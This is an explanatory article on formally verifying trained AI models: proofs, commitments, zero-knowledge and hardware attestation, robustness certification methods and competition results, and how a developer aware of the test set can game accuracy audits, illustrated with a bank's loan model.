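# Which properties of trained AI systems can be formally verified, and what each proof allows a verifier to conclude

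## What a proof about a trained model says, and who checks it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a precisely stated property. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and software, and researchers now apply it to trained AI models so that someone can rely on a claim about a model without taking the developer's word for it. They use methods from cryptography and secure hardware for the same purpose.

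A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. To set them, the developer gathers training data (in the simplest case, a list of inputs paired with correct answers) and runs a training procedure. This algorithm repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces it. Each shift is one training step, and a run can consist of many thousands of steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run and normally deploy the last one. A person can learn very little about the model by reading its weights. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, crudely compares a deep neural network to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that no programmer would be likely to write.

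The party that makes a claim about a model is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023), the prover is typically the company that trained the model and the verifier is a regulator or a customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) adds another kind of verifier, governments that want to know whether other countries are following international rules. It also distinguishes assessment, such as working out what data went into a model, from verification, such as confirming or refuting that the developer trained a given model on a given dataset.

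It may not be legally or commercially possible for the prover to hand over everything, because, as Duddu and colleagues point out, training data may be too sensitive or too valuable to share. Full disclosure also doesn't protect the verifier, since a dishonest prover can hand over a different dataset from the one it used.

A bank might use a model to screen loan applications. From details such as an applicant's income, debts and years in their current job, the model predicts "will repay" or "will default", and the bank lends to those predicted to repay. The bank trained the model on its own records of past loans and wants to keep both the records and the weights secret, but a regulator wants to check the model. This is a realistic situation in Europe, where *Annex III* of the AI Act lists evaluating creditworthiness as a high-risk use. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guidance page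 from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the requirements for such systems include quality criteria for data and "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Nobody can prove that a model meets the accuracy requirement until someone turns "appropriate level of accuracy" into a statement that is definitely true or false.

### The parts of a claim

In traditional verification, $M \models P$ means that the system $M$ satisfies the property $P$. For trained models, Wing proposes $D, M \models P$, where $D$ is the data on which the property is supposed to hold. If the prover and verifier don't trust each other, the claim must also state what the verifier assumes. A complete claim therefore specifies a model, a property, a scope and some trust assumptions.

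A proof has to identify the model it covers, because the bank could show the regulator one set of weights and run another. The usual remedy is a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it will no longer match if the bank changes them. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test data, since a developer who knew the test in advance could tune the model to it. The paper's proofs cover a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so applying a result to the original model requires a further argument that the rounding changed little.

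The predicate is the exact yes-or-no statement to be proved, such as "the model errs on at most 5% of these 10,000 records". "The model is accurate" is too vague to qualify. Choosing the predicate is a separate job from proving it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the two jobs in separate sections and defines verification as "assessing if the system works as specified". A system can therefore pass verification even if the specification is bad. In Wing's example, a model that recognises cars should give the same answer on the road whether or not a car has a dent in its side, but on a factory's quality-control line the dent should change the answer. A proof that dents make no difference would therefore confirm correct behaviour on the road but reveal a defect in the factory.

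The scope is what the predicate ranges over. For the loan model, it could be a fixed dataset, a probability distribution that represents future applicants, or a region of inputs, such as every application close to a given one. It could also be a past training run, in which case the statement concerns where the weights came from. Wing says the first question in proving anything about a trained model is what to quantify over, and adds that nobody should want a property to hold for all distributions, because a model is only meant to work on those that arise in the real world.

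Trust assumptions vary with the relationship between the parties. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, where the auditor may look at the training data, from certification, where the two sides distrust each other. In certification, the verifier sees no data and does not assume that the prover followed the prescribed training steps. The verifier must still trust that the committed dataset is authentic, because the cryptography will not detect it if the bank commits to records of invented borrowers.

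### Three predicates written out

Write $h$ for the loan model, so that $h(x)$ is its prediction for application $x$. Suppose the regulator holds an audit set $S$ of $n$ past loans $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ records whether the borrower repaid. A claim about accuracy on that set is

$$\mathrm{err}_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]\;\le\; t.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the left side is the share of wrong predictions. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $t = 0.05$, the predicate is true if the model makes at most 500 mistakes.

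A claim about origin looks quite different:

$$h = \mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}}).$$

The equation means that running the declared training procedure on the declared data gives exactly this model. *ZKBoost* (2026) uses a predicate of this form for XGBoost, a method that builds a model out of many decision trees. The equation only makes sense if Train is a function, so that the same data always gives the same model. Most training procedures draw random numbers, so in practice the statement must also fix the random seed and every setting of the algorithm.

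A claim about stability covers all inputs near one application $x$:

$$h(x') = h(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert \le r.$$

Here $r$ is a distance that the parties choose, and the property is called local robustness. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output, where the output condition must hold whenever the input condition does. For local robustness, the input condition is that the input lies within $r$ of $x$, and the output condition is that the prediction stays the same. Someone must also set the units in which distance is measured, because they determine, for example, whether €500 of monthly income is a bigger change than one year of employment.

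### Four ways to establish a predicate

One way to prove a property of a trained model is to analyse its weights mathematically. Software treats the network as a set of equations and works out which outputs are possible for a whole region of inputs at once, instead of testing the region's infinitely many points one by one. (The literature also calls these programs "verifiers", but here the word means the party that relies on the result.) *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three answers such programs can return: the property holds, a counterexample, or inconclusive. The analysis needs full access to the weights. Reuel and colleagues cite its use on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but note that many of the methods become prohibitively complex on state-of-the-art models.

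Re-execution, the most direct method, repeats the computation and compares the results. To check the error predicate, a regulator with the weights runs the model on the audit set and counts the mistakes. A training run can be enormous, so checkers usually repeat only parts of it. Under *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning runs, the developer commits to checkpoints as training proceeds. An unpredictable random draw then picks a few segments, and the checker re-runs each from its starting checkpoint and measures how much the result differs from the committed one. The two rarely match exactly, because computers round after every addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed that discrepancy for a model of 1.6 billion weights by using the same order of additions on all hardware, so anyone can replay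 a training step on an ordinary machine and get the same bits. They also published the data and the checkpoints, which the bank would not do.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about committed data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the construction that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes, the prover rewrites the computation as a system of algebraic equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. A matrix multiplication becomes a list of multiply-and-add equations. Functions that are hard to express this way, such as exponentials, are handled with tables of permitted input-output pairs. The secret solution to the equations consists of the weights and every intermediate value, and the prover commits to all of it. Many of the equations state that a large sum equals some value $v$. A procedure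 called sumcheck lets the verifier test such a claim without adding up the terms, and it needs only $n$ exchanges for a sum of $2^n$ terms. In each exchange, the prover sends a simple polynomial that summarises the remaining sum, and the verifier replies with a random number, which halves the remaining problem. A prover with a false sum would have to guess these numbers in advance to pass, so the verifier almost certainly catches it.

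Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues put the time needed to prove a single pass of a text through a 13-billion-weight language model at close to 15 minutes. Proving the training of even a simple logistic regression has taken hundreds to thousands of times as long as the training itself.

With hardware attestation, the verifier relies on a chip. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that outside software can't read or alter. The processor hashes the program loaded into it, the program adds hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a key built into the hardware signs all the hashes. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that runs the developer's model and the auditor's test inside such an environment, so neither side sees the other's secrets, and sends the signed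 result to a public registry. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations on large language models.

An ordinary attestation records only the environment's starting state, so if an attacker exploits a bug to swap the weights after the chip has measured them, the signature is still valid. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to close this gap by watching memory writes during the computation. The monitor slowed two small test models by average factors of 1.07 and 2.13. The paper's threat model excludes physical attacks on the machine, and the verifier still has to trust the manufacturer. These limits may be acceptable to a regulator and a domestic bank, but two rival governments might not agree on whose chips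 to trust.

### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it can certify every true one. Zero-knowledge proofs meet a slightly weaker standard of soundness, which Liang and colleagues define as giving a cheating prover with realistic computing power only a negligible chance of success. Some other methods make errors often enough to matter. Duddu and colleagues tested a statistical check that infers the make-up of the training data from a model's weights, with the false acceptance rate set at 5%. At that rate, a regulator who checked 200 non-compliant banks would wrongly pass about ten of them.

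For programs that analyse weights, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness as producing only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and completeness as producing one or the other for any network in finite time. Many practical tools are incomplete because this makes them faster. If an incomplete tool can't certify that the loan decision is stable around some applicant, the decision may still be stable. A counterexample shows that it is not, because it consists of two nearly identical applications with opposite outcomes, which the regulator can confirm by running both through the model.

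### The regulator's questions

With these terms, the regulator's concerns about the loan model become separate statements:

| Question | Predicate | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| How often was the model wrong about past borrowers? | $\mathrm{err}_S(h)\le t$ | Audit set $S$ |
| How often will it be wrong about new applicants? | $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y]\le t$ | Distribution $D$ |
| Can a trivial change to an application flip the decision? | $h(x')=h(x)$ for all $x'$ within $r$ of $x$ | Region around $x$ |
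| Does it approve men and women at similar rates? | The two approval rates in $S$ differ by at most $g$ | Audit set $S$ |
| Did the bank train it on the records it declared? | $h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}})$ | Training run |
| Did training limit what the model can leak about one customer? | Every step capped each record's influence and added the declared noise | Training run |
| Did the bank have the right to use all the records? | Every record in $S_{\mathrm{train}}$ has a valid licence, and $h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}})$ | Dataset and training run |

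The two accuracy questions look nearly the same, but a count of mistakes on old loans supports a claim about new applicants only with extra assumptions about how the old loans relate to the new ones. The old loans may not represent new applicants well, because the bank's records show repayment only for people who got a loan. Some questions have no row in the table. Wing warns that properties such as transparency or ethics "have yet to be formalized or may not be formalizable", so a regulator who asks whether the loan model is ethical has not yet stated a property that anyone could prove.

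The rows also divide into two groups. Accuracy, stability and equal approval rates are targeted properties, meaning properties of the finished weights, however they were produced. The claim that the model came from a declared training run on declared data requires a training proof. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction for their own system, which proves the score that a committed model attains on the auditor's data and deliberately leaves out how training produced the model. The computation needed for a proof therefore doesn't grow with the length of the training run, and the auditor can switch from average error to a fairness gap or a safety test by changing only the last piece of the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that combines the two kinds of proof. The developer first proves that the committed weights came from training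 on the committed data, then answers whatever questions an auditor asks about the weights or the data. This combination still requires all the computation of a training proof, so a verifier with limited resources has to know what each kind of proof establishes alone.

A regulator who accepts a zero-knowledge proof of $h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}})$ does not learn the loan model's error rate. The data and the training procedure determine the weights, and the weights determine everything the model does, but the regulator sees neither the records nor the weights and so can't calculate the rate. A proof that the model errs on at most 5% of the audit set gives the regulator a bound on its error rate there, but doesn't establish how the model was trained, and would be just as valid if the bank had used stolen records.

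## Robustness: guarantees for every input in a region

A regulator may worry that a trivial change to an application could flip the bank's decision. The model $h$ is locally robust at an application $x$ if $h(x')=h(x)$ for every $x'$ within a radius $r$ of $x$. A typical classifier calculates a score and turns it into a decision. Suppose the loan model predicts "will repay" whenever its score $f(x)$ is positive. A verifier can then prove robustness around an approved application by showing that the lowest score in the region is above zero.

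The most common distance measure is the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$. Under this measure, $x'$ lies within $r$ of $x$ if each number in the application changes by at most $r$, so the region is a box centred on $x$.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that testing can't establish robustness because a test checks one input, while the claim covers every input in the region. Trying every input is infeasible even when the region is finite. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each may change by at most one, the region can contain $3^{3072}$ images, a number with 1,466 digits.

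Instead of searching at random, developers can use a gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges the input within the region in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the attack finds an input with the wrong decision, the model isn't robust in that region, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 test problems, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from such attacks. A simple tool that relied on a standard gradient attack found none of the hidden counterexamples, while the competition's winner found 45.

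### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to cover a whole region is to push intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny loan model with two inputs, say income and years in the current job, both rescaled:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For the applicant $x=(1,\,0.5)$, the score is $1.5-0.5=1$, so the model predicts repayment. The table shows the intervals at each step of the network for two radii.

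| Quantity | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $[0.9,\,1.1]$ | $[0.7,\,1.3]$ |
| $x_2$ | $[0.4,\,0.6]$ | $[0.2,\,0.8]$ |
| $x_1+x_2$ | $[1.3,\,1.7]$ | $[0.9,\,2.1]$ |
| $x_1-x_2$ | $[0.3,\,0.7]$ | $[-0.1,\,1.1]$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | $[1.3,\,1.7]$ | $[0.9,\,2.1]$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | $[0.3,\,0.7]$ | $[0,\,1.1]$ |
| $f(x)$ | $[0.6,\,1.4]$ | $[-0.2,\,2.1]$ |

The lowest possible sum of two intervals is the sum of their lower ends. The lowest possible difference is the lower end of the first minus the upper end of the second. In a real network, the same rule applies to a whole layer $y=Wx+b$. If $W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones, and the inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, then the outputs lie between $W^+l+W^-u+b$ and $W^+u+W^-l+b$.

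With $r=0.1$, the score is at least 0.6, which proves that every applicant in the box gets the same decision. With $r=0.3$, the lower bound is $-0.2$ and the proof fails, but the model is still robust because the true minimum score is 0.4. If $x_1\ge x_2$, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged and the score is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.4. If $x_1<x_2$, the second ReLU returns zero and the score is $x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.9.

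The method lost this because it treated the two ReLUs as unrelated. Its bound of $-0.2$ combines a sum of 0.9 with a difference of 1.1, but no applicant can have both, because the sum requires an income of $x_1=0.7$ and the difference requires $x_1=1.3$.

Interval bound propagation is therefore incomplete, but it is still sound because the interval always contains every score the model can produce. The intervals also get looser from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced better bounds with intervals in parts of some networks, the lower bound worsened by 5.64 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer one.

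### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method behind many of today's leading tools, tracks how each quantity in the network depends on the inputs. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above or below it, whichever gives a safe bound. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer, and continues until the bound is a linear formula in the inputs alone. The lowest value of this formula over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where every input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and every other input is at the upper end.

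In the example with $r=0.3$, the first ReLU only ever receives positive numbers, so it needs no replacement. The second receives some $z$ between $-0.1$ and $1.1$. Its output enters the score with a minus sign, so a lower bound on the score needs a line above the ReLU. The line that joins the two ends of its graph gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{11}{12}(z+0.1)$, and therefore

$$f(x)\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac{11}{12}(x_1-x_2+0.1)\;=\;\tfrac{1}{12}x_1+\tfrac{23}{12}x_2-\tfrac{11}{120}.$$

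The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1=0.7$, $x_2=0.2$, where it equals 0.35. This lower bound is positive, so CROWN certifies the region, which the interval bounds could not. The bound is close to the true minimum of 0.4.

The lines depend on the range of inputs each ReLU can receive, so CROWN must first bound every earlier layer in the same way. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, the computation grows in proportion to $m^2n^3$. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound, but both methods are still incomplete.

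### Exact answers and what they cost

Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. If the bound on a region is too loose, the tool splits the region and bounds each part separately, repeating until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. In the example, splitting at $x_1=1$ makes even plain intervals tight enough for a proof. For $x_1$ between 0.7 and 1, the sum is at least 0.9 and the difference at most 0.8. For $x_1$ between 1 and 1.3, the sum is at least 1.2 and the difference at most 1.1. The score is therefore at least 0.1 in both parts.

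For networks with many inputs, tools usually split on the ReLUs instead. They treat negative and nonnegative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each. β-CROWN builds these conditions into the linear bounds, so that a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. But $k$ undecided ReLUs produce up to $2^k$ cases.

An older complete approach uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe the network and the opposite of the desired property, so any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. In 2017, Katz and colleagues built such a solver, Reluplex, and applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and movements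 of the aircraft, and five possible advisories. The properties covered ranges of flight situations, not just small boxes around recorded examples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The Reluplex paper also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. One of the competition's benchmarks uses much the same translation. Each network input stands for a logical variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One part of the network evaluates the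 formula, and the other produces a positive number if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, which rules that input out. A method that always verified such networks quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that people want to verify are often much easier.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in that year's main track. The July 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

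That overall share somewhat overstates the tools' performance, because almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark with networks of only about 4,000 weights, and the winner solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest. The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, which were 20 seconds per problem for the small networks, 100 seconds for several image classifiers and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

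The number of weights in a network is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The regions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The winner did much worse on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 weights each. It solved 61.5% of those problems, although the networks were unusually shallow and no pixel value could change by more than $1/255$ of its range. The transformer is also the architecture of today's language models, and its attention mechanism involves operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU.

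Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained for changes of up to $2/255$ per pixel value, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it both correct and robust on 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained for changes of up to $8/255$, classified 57.2% correctly and was proved correct and robust on 35.5%. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image.

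The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. That benchmark contains few if any counterexamples, so it would probably not have exposed false proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a regulator who accepts a robustness result also has to trust the tool's code, and would do well to run more than one tool.

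### Language models and randomized smoothing

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues contrast the competition's networks with language models that have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even VGGNet-16 has less than a thousandth as many parameters as those models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that SMT solvers and bound propagation still work only on small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

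Besides the problem of size, nobody has a satisfactory definition of the region for text. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the competition's benchmark on sentences, a language model turns each sentence and a set of rewordings into lists of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all these lists, and entrants must determine whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. Each proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and it doesn't apply to rewordings that fall outside the box.

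Randomized smoothing can handle much larger models, because it only needs to run them. It replaces the model $h$ with a smoothed model $g$. To decide on an application, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs $h$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that $h$ answers "will repay" with probability $p>\tfrac12$ on a noisy copy of $x$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every $x'$ whose straight-line distance from $x$ is less than

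$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This works because the noisy copies of two nearby applications largely overlap. If the application moves by a distance $d$, the probability of "will repay" can fall to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$ but no lower, whatever $h$ is, and this stays above one half as long as $d<R$.

The verifier has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If all of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "will repay", the verifier can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about $3.2\sigma$. A regulator who collects 1,000 such certificates should allow for about one being false. The certificate applies to $g$, not $h$, so the bank would have to use $g$ for its real decisions, which takes thousands of runs per applicant. More noise allows a larger radius but blurs the differences between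 applicants that the model needs for its predictions.

For language models, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs rather than prove a claim about every input. Such a bound can be useful, but unlike a robustness proof for a region, it allows some bad outputs to exist.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The calculations above treat every score as an exact real number. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so its results depend on rounding and on the order of operations. In ordinary double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1.

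A careful tool rounds its bounds outwards, so the reported interval contains the exact score. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness. They show that it doesn't imply practical soundness, which means bounding the score that the deployed network produces on its own hardware. They demonstrate the difference with networks built to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the tools they tested were vulnerable to these networks.

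Rounding errors will rarely matter for an honestly trained network with a comfortable margin, such as the 0.6 in the example. But a dishonest bank could use a sum like the one above as a hidden switch that is off in the exact calculation and on in the branch offices. The remedy would be to settle exactly which arithmetic the deployed model uses and prove the bound for that arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes considerably more computation.

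The competition has the same difficulty deciding whether a counterexample is genuine. Since 2026 the organisers have run each one through a fixed version of a standard program. If the input meets the specification exactly and the output misses it by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that any answer in such borderline cases depends on the implementation.

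### Certificates in zero knowledge

CROWN and the other exact or linear methods need the weights, which the bank wants to keep secret. In 2026 Zhong and colleagues presented PANDA, a system for proving the result of a CROWN calculation on committed weights. The bank runs CROWN privately in whole-number arithmetic, commits to the weights and every intermediate result, and then proves that each result follows from the earlier ones.

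Most steps are matrix multiplications, which such proof systems handle well. The straight lines are harder to check, because each must stay on the right side of a curve over a whole interval, and the proof system can check only individual points. For the line above a ReLU, two points are enough, because a line that meets the graph at both ends of the interval stays on or above it in between. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, PANDA must check four points: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The search for good lines is slow, but it can be done outside the proof, since the verifier only needs to know that the lines are valid.

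The timings below are for classifiers of handwritten digits on a single processor core. Each proof covers one image.

| Network | Weights (approx.) | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons wide, ReLU | 16,000 | 23 s | 1 s | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 wide, ReLU | 1.9 million | 102 s | 5 s | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 wide, ReLU | 2.9 million | 226 s | 10 s | 17 MB |
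| 4 layers, 1,024 wide, tanh (S-shaped) | 2.9 million | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |

The earlier system FairProof could handle only about 100 parameters. For the four-layer ReLU network, the proof takes roughly 500 times as long as running CROWN alone, which takes 0.44 seconds. Certificates for 1,000 applicants would take about 63 hours on one core, which is practical for a bank, and the work is easy to spread over many cores.

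PANDA isn't ready for the loan model, though. The timed implementation doesn't hide the weights, because Zhong and colleagues used simpler versions of the cryptographic protocols. They expect full secrecy to slow the prover by only a small constant factor. More seriously, the proof concerns a network rounded to whole numbers, and they have not proved that the rounded calculation guarantees robustness even for that network, let alone for the floating-point original. In their tests, PANDA certified every case that CROWN had certified, and for each of the digit networks its bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 7% on average. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the rounding is safe. Azkaban, which other researchers developed at the same time, does prove that its rounding is safe, but its proving is slower and its proofs are much larger.

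PANDA's public statement also contains the input $x$, so anyone who checks a loan model's certificate sees the applicant's details. The regulator may be entitled to see them, but the bank couldn't simply publish the certificates.

### What the regulator may conclude

Suppose the bank commits to its weights before the regulator picks 1,000 past applications. The regulator picks them because the bank could choose clear-cut ones. The two sides agree on a scale for each number in an application and on a radius $r$, and the bank returns valid certificates for 900 of the applications. The regulator can conclude that, for each of these 900, the committed model gives the same decision to every application within $r$ of it under the agreed distance measure. If the proof is about a version of the model that uses exact real-number arithmetic, or about a rounded copy, the conclusion holds only for that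 version. Extending it to the model used in the branch offices requires a further argument about rounding.

The other 100 applications remain undecided unless someone finds a counterexample. Even a good model can be expected to fail on some applications, because any model that approves some people and rejects others has a boundary between them, and a small change can move an applicant near that boundary across it. The proofs don't cover applicants outside the 900 certified regions, changes larger than $r$, or changes to details that the regions held fixed. If the regulator wants to know whether a woman would get the same decision as an otherwise identical man, the region has to include that change, and the claim is then one of individual fairness.

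The certificates also don't show that any of the 900 decisions was right, because a model that rejects every applicant is locally robust at every input, for any radius.

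## Accuracy: from a test score to a claim about new data

To rule out a model that is stable but wrong, the regulator needs a claim about accuracy. The narrowest such claim limits the model's error on a fixed audit set $S$. A broader one limits its true error, the probability of a mistake on a random applicant from the distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

The most ambitious claim is about applicants from a different population $D'$, such as the one that replaces $D$ in a recession. A model could be right about 97% of the audit set, 92% of new applicants from $D$ and 80% of applicants in a recession.

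An ordinary zero-knowledge proof of accuracy establishes only how accurate the model is on the audit set, because that set is part of the statement proved. It puts no limit on the model's mistakes on other data. A model that had memorised the outcomes of the audit loans and rejected every other applicant would pass with a perfect score.

A test score is good evidence about new cases if the tester drew the test cases at random from the right population and the developer built the model without knowing them. The proof does not establish that either condition holds.

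### When the developer knows the audit set

The second condition often fails in practice. Many proposed auditing schemes allow public datasets, and a company that audits another company's model typically shows the developer the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines what a dishonest developer could do with that knowledge. In the experiments, the developer chose training data with the audit set in mind, then trained a model on that data in the normal way. One model scored over 99% on the audit set but less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

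Luck and colleagues attacked accuracy audits on six standard datasets, two of which contain credit records. In each case, the model kept a high audit score while its accuracy on other data fell. The attack worked even when the attacker knew only a small fraction of the audit set. Most of the experiments used decision trees, for which they also proved that the attack succeeds. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the effect was smaller. On employment data, a network averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out records.

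A regulator can't prevent this by also demanding a training proof, $h=\mathrm{Train}(S_{\mathrm{train}})$, because the dishonest developer does run the declared procedure on the declared data. The deception is in the choice of data, which the training proof does not cover.

A verifier could also test whether the training data and the audit data seem to come from the same population. Luck and colleagues tried two common statistical tests, one comparing averages and one comparing spreads, and neither detected the manipulated data. They also proved that a developer can always get past the test that compares averages. Some other test might still work, though they think it unlikely.

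They then examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Four of the nine certify accuracy, but three of those don't specify whether the developer must commit to the model before seeing the audit data. Their designers suggest using public datasets, which would expose the schemes to the attack. In the fourth, by Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model and the client commits to the test set before either reveals anything. Both also deposit money, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

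The attack doesn't break any of the cryptography. Every proof in these experiments would validly establish a true statement about the audit set, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a statement about new customers.

### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy is mainly a matter of doing things in the right order. Luck and colleagues set out a protocol with three steps:

1. The bank commits to its weights.
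2. The regulator draws $n$ cases independently at random from $D$ and sends them to the bank.
3. The bank proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error on these cases is at most $t+\delta$, where $t$ is the target error and $\delta$ is a margin for bad luck in the draw.

Since the bank can't change the weights after the first step, each case in the sample is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$. This holds however the bank trained the model and whatever data it used. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of $n$ such tosses is likely to stray from the true probability:

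$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{err}_S(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(h)|\ge\delta\,\big]\;\le\;2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

If the bank saw the sample first, the tosses would no longer be independent of the model, and the inequality wouldn't apply.

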